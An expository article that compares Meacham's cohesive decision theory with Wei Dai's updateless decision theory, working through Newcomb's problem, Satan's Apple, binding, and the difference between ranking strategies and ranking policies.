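# Cohesive Decision Theory and Updateless Decision Theory on Newcomb-like Problems

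## Choosing an act and choosing a plan

Cohesive decision theory and updateless decision theory are two theories of rational choice. On most such theories, an agent takes the option with the best prospects given everything it now believes. On these two, the agent carries out its part of the plan that looked best before any of its evidence came in, where a plan is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face. Wei Dai set out the updateless theory on an internet forum in 2009, and the philosopher Christopher Meacham published the cohesive theory in 2010. Both differ most visibly from their rivals in Newcomb-like problems, where someone has predicted the agent's choice and the payoff depends on the prediction. In such problems, the act that looks best at the moment of choice can belong to a plan that looked poor from the start.

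### Credence, utility and expected utility

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values a possible outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the credence that this outcome comes about if the agent performs the act, and adds up the products. A raffle ticket that costs $15 and offers a one-in-five chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5, provided utility rises in step with dollars, as it does in all the money examples below. Standard decision theory requires an act whose expected utility no alternative exceeds. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, the article that introduced cohesive decision theory, writes the sum this way:

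EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

Here each w is a way the world might be, u(w) is its utility, and cr(w : a) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that it performs act a.

Most of the difficulty comes from that supposition. The credences have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that the effort will be wasted whether he passes or fails. He has forgotten that studying makes a pass more likely. An act can raise the credence of an outcome in two ways, by helping to bring it about or merely by being a sign of it. Evidential decision theorists count both, while causal decision theorists count only the first.

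### Newcomb's problem

The two theories disagree about a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) first discussed in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise it left that box empty. The agent knows all this, and nothing it does now can change the contents. Nozick specified only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Here, the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the figure used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017).

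In this example, an undecided agent gives credence 0.5 to each of its two acts. The table shows its credence in each of the four possibilities before it supposes an act, after it supposes one evidentially (by conditioning), and after it supposes one causally (by imaging).

| Possibility | Payoff | Credence at the start | Conditioning on one box | Conditioning on both | Imaging on one box | Imaging on both |
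|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million inside | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Takes one box, empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Takes both, million inside | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, opaque box empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility | | | 990,000 | 11,000 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

Conditioning on an act means keeping only the possibilities in which the agent performs it and rescaling their credences so that they again add up to 1. If the agent conditions on one-boxing, the two lower rows drop out and the two upper credences double, which gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Conditioning on two-boxing gives 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. The verdict does not need a marvellous predictor either: with these prizes, anything better than 50.05%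 accuracy is enough. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes use of this, arguing that experimenters could stage a genuine Newcomb problem with a merely decent predictor and present-day means. (He thinks the right choice in such an experiment is to take both boxes.)

Imaging takes each possibility in which the agent does not perform the act and moves its credence to the nearest possibility in which the agent does. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) explains that conditioning spreads the credence of the excluded worlds over all the remaining worlds in proportion to what they already had, while imaging sends each excluded world's credence to its own closest neighbours. For causal purposes, the closest neighbours share the same past. So when the agent images on one-boxing, the 0.005 on "takes both, million inside" moves to "takes one box, million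 inside", and the 0.495 on "takes both, opaque box empty" moves to "takes one box, empty", which leaves the probability that the opaque box contains the million unchanged.

The totals of 500,000 and 501,000 arise only because the agent starts out undecided. If it is instead 90% sure it will take both boxes, its credence that the million is there is 0.108, and imaging gives 108,000 for one box and 109,000 for two. Whatever the agent's initial credence, imaging favours two-boxing by $1,000, while the conditioned figures stay at 990,000 and 11,000. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* pairs conditioning with learning and imaging with bringing about, and illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, but bringing it about by buying one leaves you poorer.

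Neal finds that fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus on which answer is right. A thought experiment in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the case for taking both boxes well. In it, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. Since you already know what her advice will be, the argument goes, you should follow it.

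The argument for taking one box is that agents who do so tend to get more money. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates the expected payoff for each kind of agent when the predictor takes the agent's decision theory into account. Causal agents reliably take both boxes, the predictor nearly always foresees this, and they average $11,000. Evidential agents average $990,000. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds a million was given a better pair of options. Meacham thinks this reply achieves little, because it shows only that causal decision theorists can explain the result consistently, which nobody doubted.

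### An act now, a plan beforehand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a rational person who expects to meet a Newcomb predictor might do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the predictor will then predict one-boxing and fill the box. Causal decision theorists can grant this and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. Their position separates the rationality of the act, judged when the boxes are already closed, from the rationality of the agent's way of choosing, judged before the predictor has done anything.

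Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats this as the real disagreement in Newcomb's problem. He asks the reader to imagine an experiment and say what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, subjects who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory her subjects use and lets the predictor respond to it, users of a one-boxing theory tend to get $1,000,000, while users of a two-boxing theory tend to get $1,000. Both results are causal facts, so Greene considers the dispute between evidential and causal expected utility a distraction. He groups Meacham's theory with earlier proposals by David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who also wanted to tie rationality more closely to success.

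An agent that could lock in its plan early would have less need of such theories. Philosophers call this binding, which means irrevocably committing now to a future course of action. The familiar example is Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to distort his values and wanted to resist them. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, found that binding can also help an agent whose values never change and who remains rational throughout.

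### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

One of their examples is Satan's Apple, which Meacham restates with numbers. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, and the third 15 seconds after that, so within two minutes he has offered her every piece. Each piece she accepts gives her utility equal to its size, so she gets 1/2 from the first and 1/4 from the second. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. She believes that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others.

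If Eve is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose Eden whether or not she takes the first one. If she is going to accept only finitely many, she will keep Eden either way. Taking the first piece gains her 1/2 in both cases, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. She therefore eats the whole apple and ends at 1 − 10 = −9, even though she can foresee this outcome and refusing every piece would have left her at 0.

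Now let Eve bind herself. At the first offer she commits to the first hundred pieces and no more, and finishes in Eden with a utility just short of 1. (No commitment is best, because a hundred and one pieces beat a hundred, but any large finite number serves her well.)

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that standard theory, which for them is causal theory, is not at fault. Agents like Eve are liable to suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisors in separate cubicles, one for each piece, all devoted to her interests. Advisor 37 knows that his answer will not influence anyone else's, so he should advise her to take piece 37. The other advisors are right to do the same for their pieces, and Eve is ruined as a result. Arntzenius and colleagues also reject a further rule of rationality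 that condemns the whole sequence of choices, since people decide one thing at a time and such a rule would give them no motive at any of those times. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, find Eve's position more troubling. They compare it to that of someone with circular preferences, from whom a clever trader can repeatedly extract money, although nothing is obviously wrong with Eve's preferences.

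Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The three authors had not put it in those words, but they confirmed to him that it was their view.

He first settles what binding has to mean here. Arntzenius and colleagues have in mind an agent with extra options. At each point of decision, she can choose, besides the ordinary acts, a "binding act" for any plan, which takes her straight to the outcome the plan would have led to. Their claim does not fit an agent who simply has the willpower to make a plan and always stick to it. If a strong-willed Eve plans to choose as standard theory requires, she still eats every piece; if she plans to do otherwise and succeeds, she is no longer following standard theory.

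Meacham objects that when binding means having extra options, adding binding acts creates a different decision problem. If a theory gives a bad result in the original problem, a good result in the new one is irrelevant. He compares this move to an older defence of causal theory. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has very probably predicted his choice and will be waiting there. Causal theory leaves him unstable, because as soon as he settles on one city the other looks safer. Some defenders replied that the instability tends to disappear if he can let a chance device decide. But a man with a device whose result Death cannot foresee has a 50% chance of survival, while the original man had almost none. Their situations are so different that causal theory's success with the device is no evidence that it serves the original man well.

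Meacham accepts the weaker principle that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to hold that result against any particular rule. So he needs an example of a rule that does avoid it, and he offers cohesive decision theory. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes the theory roughly as telling an agent to do what it would have committed itself to doing if it had been able to choose at the very start of its life. The agent needs neither a binding act nor an earlier resolution. Eve may stop after some finite number of pieces because she would have been content to bind herself to a plan of stopping there.

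I think this shows that the Binding Principle can't be used as an excuse in every case, but it is a weaker objection to standard theory.

Meacham's argument shows that Eve's ruin counts against the theory she followed, to be weighed with everything else, but advisor 37 still gains nothing for her by refusing his piece. Meacham allows that some form of standard theory may prove the most plausible, and he admits that his own rule has awkward results. In one case, an alcoholic expects to give in and drink if she goes to the local bar. Going and staying sober looks better than staying at home, so under the cohesive rule she should go, even though she believes she will probably not keep to the plan.

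### Two origins

Meacham wrote for philosophers, in reply to other philosophers. A draft of his article is dated 20 May 2009, and the final version appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010. He asks which acts any agent with credences, utilities and a set of available acts ought to perform, and leaves aside how the agent ought to reason its way to them. Cohesive decision theory occupies only a few pages near the end of the article, with much of the detail in a long footnote.

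Dai (2009) set out to design a decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted in August 2009 on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been discussing the paradoxes of existing theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky had not published his own timeless decision theory, and Dai combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai's post and Meacham's article do not cite each other.

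Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and a data string representing all its memories and observations, and it must return an output string. The question is what the code should be, so running it cannot settle what to return. Other programs, such as a predictor, may contain the same code or different code that always gives the same output. Dai therefore has the algorithm consider what would follow in every program it cares about if it returned one output instead of another.

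## How each theory picks an act

### Ranking strategies from the start

Meacham builds cohesive decision theory from the same materials as standard theory. He defines a decision problem as an agent's current credences, its current utilities and the acts available to it. For example, suppose a commuter dislikes both getting wet and carrying things, and can take her umbrella or leave it. She faces one decision problem while she is 70% confident of rain, and a different one if a new forecast lowers her confidence to 20%.

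A comprehensive strategy is a function that takes in any decision problem and returns one of the acts available in it. It covers every combination of credences, utilities and acts, including combinations the agent will never meet and credences no sensible person would hold. Always performing the act with the highest expected utility is one such strategy, provided the agent has some fixed way of breaking ties. Standard decision theory is therefore one of the candidates that a cohesive agent has to rank. It ranks them by their cohesive expected utility:

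CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy, ic stands for the agent's initial credences, and iu for its initial utilities. This is the ordinary formula for expected utility with a strategy in place of an act, and with initial credences and utilities in place of current ones. (Philosophers can read "initial" in several ways. Meacham leans towards the ur-prior, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all.)

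As in the ordinary formula, the colon marks a supposition and has two readings. In the evidential version of the theory, the agent conditions its initial credences on the proposition that it follows the strategy. In the causal version, it images them on that proposition.

The agent ranks the strategies, applies the best one to the decision problem it now faces, and performs the act that the strategy outputs. The agent's current credences are part of the input to that strategy, but they don't affect the ranking.

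### How learning still counts

An agent that ranks its options by initial credences can still use what it has learned, and an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* helps to show why. Dai based it on an earlier example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's to illustrate the updateless theory, but it fits the cohesive theory equally well.

An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so a prediction of 0.5 always scores −1 and a fully confident correct prediction scores 0. Over all ten draws, an agent that always says 0.5 scores −10, while one that always states the proportion of red balls left in the urn scores −7.98.

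The second agent gets that total whatever the order of the balls. In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white, and the agent's predicted probabilities of red are 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0, 0, 0. All 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely, and along each one the probabilities the agent gave to the colours that came up multiply to 1/252, whose base-2 logarithm is −7.98.

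A cohesive agent compares strategies using the credences it had before the first draw. The strategy "state my current credence in red" does better by those credences than "state 0.5". If the first ball is red and the agent updates in the ordinary way, its credence that the next ball is red falls to 4/9. The agent feeds the strategy a decision problem that includes this credence, so the strategy returns 4/9.

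Standard theory gives the same answer. The first ball is red half the time, so a prediction made after a red first ball contributes half its expected score to the value of the whole strategy. Halving the score of every possible prediction doesn't change which one is highest. The same reasoning applies to any problem in which the agent's act in one situation affects neither the probability of the other situations nor what the agent gets in them. The best plan then consists of the acts that look best in each situation after updating. This can fail when there is a predictor, because what it does in one situation can depend on what the agent would do in another.

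Several people have objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that this is hard to turn into an argument. If "reasonable" means maximising ordinary expected utility, the objection presupposes that standard theory is right. If it means doing what cohesive theory prescribes, the agent already does what is reasonable by its current credences, since those credences are already factored into the strategy. He says cohesive theory deserves belief to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct.

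Barnett, in the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, objects that Meacham says what initial credences are but has little to say about why an ideally rational agent should use them. Following Greene, Barnett thinks that someone who reasons their way to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem takes up an earlier standpoint in time, which is different from taking up a standpoint with less evidence. Barnett's own theory therefore starts from the agent's current credences and supposes, causally, that the agent had a different policy. The objection seems fair. Meacham's reply shows that it doesn't refute him, but gives no independent reason to use initial credences.

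### When no strategy is best

Satan's Apple, the case in which Eve loses Eden if she accepts infinitely many pieces, has no best strategy. Taking the first ten pieces is worth 1 − 1/1,024, taking eleven is worth slightly more, and no strategy reaches 1. When no ordinary act is best, Meacham lets the agent choose any act whose value is within some tiny margin of the upper limit. If the same rule is applied to strategies with a margin of 1/1,000, taking the first ten pieces is enough.

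But taking the first ten pieces and also the fiftieth, or the first ten and the five-thousandth, is good enough too. Every piece is included in some acceptable strategy, so cohesive theory permits Eve to stop but never requires her to. If she switched to a different acceptable strategy at each offer, she could still eat the whole apple. Meacham accepts this weaker verdict because he needed only a rule that doesn't force Eve into disaster. He notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and require Eve to stop if she has planned in advance to do so. Cohesive theory is less demanding because the agent needs no earlier plan, but this also means that nothing commits her to one acceptable strategy over another.

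### A version that uses only the present

The first formula has an oddity. Two people could have exactly the same credences, utilities and options today, and the theory could still require different acts of them because they started out with different credences. Standard theories never do this, since their verdicts depend only on the current decision problem. Meacham therefore gives a second formula that shares this feature:

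CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here each icᵢ is a set of credences that the agent might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is its current credence that it did start with that set. The agent calculates what the strategy would be worth under each set, using its current utilities u, and then averages the results, weighting each by cr(icᵢ).

Suppose an agent has partly forgotten the credences it started with. It is 70% sure that they made strategy A worth 10 and strategy B worth 0, and 30% sure that they made A worth 0 and B worth 20. A scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and B scores 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent follows A. If it started with the second set of credences, it would have followed B under the first formula.

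The second formula is also less stable. Under the first, the agent's ranking of strategies never changes, but under the second it can change with the agent's beliefs about its own past. For example, if new evidence leaves the agent evenly divided about its starting point, A is worth 5 and B is worth 10, so the agent switches to B.

Changes in values matter even more. Meacham describes someone who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later cares only about money. She should keep promoting happiness under the first formula, which still ranks strategies by her initial utilities, but she should pursue money under the second. Meacham does not choose between the two versions, and he did not need to for his purposes, because either one keeps Eve from being driven out of Eden.

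Meacham has one more reason to like the second version. He calls a decision rule self-recommending when the strategies its followers act on are among those the rule ranks highest. Causal theory fails this test in Satan's Apple, where it ranks taking just the first hundred pieces above behaving like a causal decision theorist. Meacham believes that the cohesive theories pass, though he warns that his definition covers only rules that depend on the current decision problem, which strictly includes only the second version.

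### What the updateless algorithm computes

Dai calls the algorithm's source code S, its input string of memories and observations X, and its output string Y. He treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the algorithm may not know which program its universe is, its designer gives it a list of programs to care about, P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history is a complete record of what happens when one of these programs runs, and it corresponds roughly to a possible world in Meacham's theory.

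If S returns Y on input X, then any program that calls S with X receives Y, and the algorithm can trace the effects from there. S's output also determines the output of any equivalent code elsewhere, and even of a subroutine that always returns just the first digit of S's output.

Often the algorithm won't be able to follow all this through. Dai therefore assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to what would follow from each output. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a three-page note with almost all the motivation taken out, writes the resulting rule as a formula. In the original theory, UDT1, the expected utility of returning Y on input X is

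EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Each E is a sequence of execution histories, one for every program on the list. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. U(E) is the utility of the whole sequence. For each possible output Y, the algorithm sums M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over every E, and it returns the output with the highest total.

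Although X appears in the formula, the algorithm never conditions on having received it. X only identifies the input for which the algorithm is now choosing an output. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential agent conditions on its act and its observations, while UDT1 drops the observations.

The urn example shows why this is less of a problem than one might expect. Suppose the algorithm's input is "the first ball was red". The runs that begin with a white ball turn out the same whatever the algorithm returns on that input. They add the same amount to the total for every output, so the algorithm can leave them out of the comparison. It arrives at 4/9 without setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest, as an agent that updates would. Dai included the example to show that his theory reproduces the effect of Bayesian updating where updating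 is appropriate.

Almost all of the difficulty is in M. Dai calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and describes his use of expected utility there as a placeholder. McAllister adds that the theory doesn't specify whether M can read the source code of the programs on the list. So UDT1 is currently closer to a template than to a finished theory. Two people can apply it correctly to the same case and get different answers because they supplied different intuitions.

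### From one output to a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai published a revision, UDT1.1, after he found a coordination game in which choosing each output separately can go wrong. A UDT1.1 algorithm ranks policies, which are functions f from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented the whole of f. Once the algorithm has found the best policy, f*, it applies f* to its actual input, X, and returns f*(X). Most of the computation goes into finding f*, which doesn't depend on the input, so an algorithm that stores f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

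Dai had assumed that the best output for each input would add up to the best policy. His first post already hinted at the later version by suggesting a search over policies as a rough method for the urn. He proposed generating random functions from histories of draws to predictions, working out the average score of each, and repeating this many times to look for a good one. The assumption holds for the urn because a prediction made after one history has no effect on the score after another.

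Cohesive theory has the same structure as UDT1.1. In both, the agent evaluates entire plans by supposing that it follows them, finds the one with the highest expected utility, and then looks up what that plan prescribes for its present situation. The strategy CS corresponds to the policy f, and ic(w : CS) to M(f, E). An agent using UDT1 instead supposes one output on one input, so M has to include a guess about what the same algorithm would do on every other input. A cohesive agent doesn't need that guess, because each strategy it considers already specifies the rest of its behaviour.

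*UDT1.01*, which opened a ten-part series of forum posts in 2024, calculates how many policies an agent would have to compare in a direct search. If the agent can see one of two things and do one of two things at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 possible histories on which it might have to act, and so about 10^308 policies. A UDT1 agent given a single input would compare only two outputs. A cleverer search doesn't help much in general, because for any policy there could be an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes all others. The post also objects that a supposedly updateless agent still relies on an enormous amount of data about its environment, which someone has written into the problem description beforehand without explaining where it came from.

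These problems are serious for Dai, who wanted a design for an AI. He described a brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real system to use something better. The problems matter less for Meacham, who leaves open how an agent should work out what to do.

### The two procedures compared

| | Cohesive theory | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Comprehensive strategies | Outputs for the input it has received | Policies |
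| Where its evidence enters | Through its current credences, which the strategy takes as input | Through the input string, which identifies the output to settle | Through the input string, which the policy takes as input |
| Where the probabilities come from | Initial credences, conditioned or imaged on a strategy | The mathematical intuition, for one output | The mathematical intuition, for a whole policy |
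| What has utility | A possible world | A sequence of execution histories | A sequence of execution histories |

The difference in inputs is easy to overlook when an agent updates correctly, because it turns its observations into the right credences. The difference is clearer when an agent makes a mistake. Two commuters might read the same forecast, which should leave both 70% confident of rain, but one reasons badly and ends up at 20%. For Meacham, they face different decision problems, so a strategy may assign taking an umbrella to one and leaving it at home to the other. A policy maps the forecast directly to an act, so it assigns both commuters the same act.

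Cohesive theory therefore needs a separate account of how agents form their beliefs. "State my current credence in red" is an excellent strategy for the urn only if the agent can expect its later credences to keep track of the balls. If it expects to lose count, some other strategy may look better from the start. In UDT1.1, the policy maps each history of draws directly to an act, so the theory doesn't need to assume that the agent updates.

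Unlike a policy, a strategy also takes the agent's current utilities as an input. Dai's algorithm has one utility function, which its designer fixes when writing the code. In that respect UDT1.1 is closer to Meacham's first formula, in which only initial utilities determine the ranking, than to his second.

Meacham is more explicit about probabilities than McAllister. He starts with a set of credences and names two known operations, conditioning and imaging, for deriving ic(w : CS) from them. In McAllister's version of UDT, M gives the final probabilities directly, and no rule connects them to any earlier credences. This makes UDT vaguer, but it also allows for an agent that can't work out all the consequences of its own code. Meacham's agents have credences that form a probability function over possible worlds, and he makes no provision for mathematical facts they haven't worked out.

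The last row of the table concerns what an agent can care about. Meacham's formula assigns a utility to each possible world separately and then takes a weighted sum. Dai's utility function evaluates all the histories together. Suppose a coin lands heads in one program on the list and tails in another, and the agent wants a certain book to be written in at least one of them. A policy that produces the book in both is then no better than a policy that produces it in one. No assignment of utilities to the two worlds separately can express that preference. If the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, Dai allows a simpler form, with a probability for each program and a utility for each history, and the sum then looks very much like Meacham's. Barnett notes that because a strategy in cohesive decision theory covers every decision problem, the description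 of an outcome must be detailed enough to include what happens in all of them.

### Are they the same theory?

In a later LessWrong thread about why academic philosophers pay so little attention to UDT, Sylvester Kollin, who has written about updateless theories, suggested that the causal version of Meacham's theory is basically "updateless CDT" (causal decision theory) and the evidential version basically "updateless EDT" (evidential decision theory). He also distinguished Meacham's theory from McClennen's older theory of resolute choice, which he considers much more permissive. Resolute choice requires an agent to keep the same preferred plan throughout a problem, and to prefer the plan it would have preferred if it could have chosen everything at once, but it doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility by its prior.

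Another participant took this to mean that cohesive theory is basically the original UDT. Dai had already accepted Kollin's equations, but he disagreed, replying that cohesive theory lacks UDT's "logical/algorithmic ontology". He meant that UDT treats the agent as a computation, which may be running in several places at once. He also corrected Kollin for classing UDT as a causal theory. He said his original version was evidential in spirit, but added that he is now confused about the matter.

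Dai draws a real distinction about what an agent supposes when it considers a plan. If a second machine runs an exact copy of the agent's program, a UDT1.1 agent that supposes its program implements f is also supposing what the copy does, because both machines run the same computation. A cohesive agent that supposes CS supposes only that it follows a certain strategy itself. What the copy does under that supposition depends on the agent's initial credences and on the meaning of the colon. An evidential cohesive agent that is certain from the start that the two machines always match will reach the same conclusion as Dai's agent, but it does so because of that belief, and an agent with other initial credences might not. If the agent uses imaging instead, even certainty may not be enough, because the copy may carry on as before in the nearest possibility where the agent follows a different strategy.

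Kollin pointed to a third way of filling in the formula, which uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's version of causal theory. In that version, as Barnett explains it, the agent's decision is a common cause of its act and of any prediction of that act. Kollin suggested that cohesive theory becomes more or less a causal form of UDT if Spohn's theory replaces the usual causal one.

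## Newcomb's problem and what links a plan to a prediction

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see into the opaque box, so it learns nothing about the prediction before it chooses. The problem therefore isolates the part of each theory that determines whether an agent who supposes that it follows a different plan should also suppose a different prediction. The grounds for the answer differ among evidential cohesive theory, causal cohesive theory and updateless decision theory (UDT).

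### Three verdicts

Meacham never calculates the cohesive expected utilities for this problem, but they follow from his formula. We can apply it to two comprehensive strategies that differ only in whether they prescribe taking the opaque box alone or both boxes when the agent meets the predictor.

An evidential cohesive agent conditions its initial credences on following each strategy. If those credences make the predictor 99% reliable about both one-boxers and two-boxers, then, given that the agent meets the predictor, the one-boxing strategy is worth $990,000 and the two-boxing strategy $11,000. An ordinary evidential theorist assigns the same values to the two acts. But a strategy covers a whole life, and most lives contain no such predictor. If the agent's initial credence that it will meet one is p, the one-boxing strategy is worth $979,000p more than the two-boxing strategy. Even when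 p is one in a million, one-boxing is ahead by about 98 cents, and two-boxing has no offsetting advantage.

The strategy matters because it is evidence about the prediction, so the agent's initial credences must leave the prediction uncertain. In a footnote, Meacham describes an agent whose initial credences already encode what is in the boxes. This agent never expects one-boxing to make it rich, so it takes both boxes.

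UDT gives the same totals for a different reason. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's source code on a description of the problem and then misreads the result one time in a hundred. The agent and the predictor run the same computation and get the same result, so the prediction is wrong only when the predictor misreads it. A policy of one-boxing therefore goes with a full box in 99% of cases and is worth 990,000, while two-boxing is worth 11,000.

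The predictor does not need a copy of the agent's code if it can work out the same answer another way. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither influences the other. The possibility that a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the circuits weakens this link but does not destroy it.

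A causal cohesive agent evaluates each strategy by imaging its initial credences on that strategy. When the agent supposes a strategy in this way, the prediction changes only if the strategy helps cause it, which depends on when the predictor made the prediction.

### A prediction made before the agent's birth

Meacham argues that the Binding Principle does not answer the complaint that causal decision theory leaves its followers poor in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist with advance warning would bind herself to one-boxing if doing so could influence the prediction. But if the predictor makes the prediction before she is born, nothing she does can influence it, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

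This example concerns an ordinary causal theorist with some extra options, but the same reasoning applies to a causal cohesive agent. Cohesive theory prescribes the acts an agent would have bound herself to, and a causal theorist would not have bound herself to one-boxing here. Meacham's formula gives the same result, because imaging on either strategy leaves the probability of a full box unchanged, which makes two-boxing better by $1,000. Reading the initial credences as an ur-prior doesn't change this, because an agent with no evidence about a prediction still can't influence it. An evidential cohesive agent still takes one box, since conditioning doesn't depend on the order of events.

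The "why ain'cha rich?" argument is the complaint that followers of a theory predictably end up poor. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential version of the cohesive rules escapes this argument, but the causal version does not when the prediction comes first. Meacham's claim at the end of his article that the cohesive rules escape it is therefore too broad.

Isaacs and Levinstein write without qualification that cohesive theory prescribes one-boxing, because the plan dates from the beginning of the agent's life "and before any predictions were made". That order holds in most versions of the problem but not in Meacham's, so their explanation doesn't apply to his.

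They bring up the theory to answer David Lewis, who accused evidential theorists of managing the news, or choosing acts for what they indicate rather than what they achieve. They reply that a cohesive agent takes one box because this conforms to a hypothetical earlier plan, not because one-boxing is good news. This reply fits a causal cohesive agent whose plan came before the prediction, but it fits an evidential one less well, because that agent prefers its plan for what following it would indicate.

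### What imaging on a strategy changes

A causal cohesive agent may be unable to influence even a prediction made yesterday, depending on what it means to follow a strategy. Suppose the agent is a thirty-year-old woman whose brain the predictor scanned yesterday.

One can think of a strategy as a disposition the agent has had from the start. In the nearest possibility where she has always been disposed to take one box, her brain was different yesterday, and the scan would probably have shown it. The prediction is then an effect of the strategy, and the expected values calculated by imaging are 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

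One can also think of an agent's strategy as just the sum of the acts she will perform. On this view, the nearest possibility where she takes one box today has the same past, including the same brain and the same scan. Two-boxing therefore earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it does in ordinary causal decision theory.

Meacham's wording supports both readings. He defines CS as the proposition that the agent "will act in accordance with" a strategy, which sounds like a claim about future acts. A cohesive agent also needs no earlier commitment, so she need not have had any particular disposition at the age of one. But he introduces the theory through binding, and a binding act has effects from the moment the agent performs it. If the theory is to prescribe what she would have bound herself to, a strategy should influence later predictions in the same way binding would have.

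The disposition reading seems closer to his purpose. Without it, causal cohesive theory could still save Eve from Satan's Apple, where her own acts cause all the harm, but it would add nothing to causal theory in Newcomb's problem. Kollin's description of the causal version as "updateless CDT" also makes the most sense on this reading.

### The policy as a cause

Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory makes the disposition reading explicit. It uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the value of one variable and works out how its effects change. In Barnett's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's policy to its act and to the prediction, which determines what is in the box. An ordinary causal theorist sets the act, which doesn't affect the box's contents. Barnett sets the policy, which affects both the act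 and the contents, and so recommends one-boxing.

This requires a rule about when the policy begins to exist. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world at the Big Bang already settles what the agent will do, but it is implausible that the agent controls the Big Bang. Barnett therefore identifies the policy with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program this is the original source code, even if that is only handwritten pseudocode, and for a person it is some collection of neurons. A prediction derived from the source code is thus an effect of the policy, even if it is made before the program first runs. But if a prediction about a person was made before she had any neurons, her policy did not cause it, and on Barnett's theory she should take both boxes.

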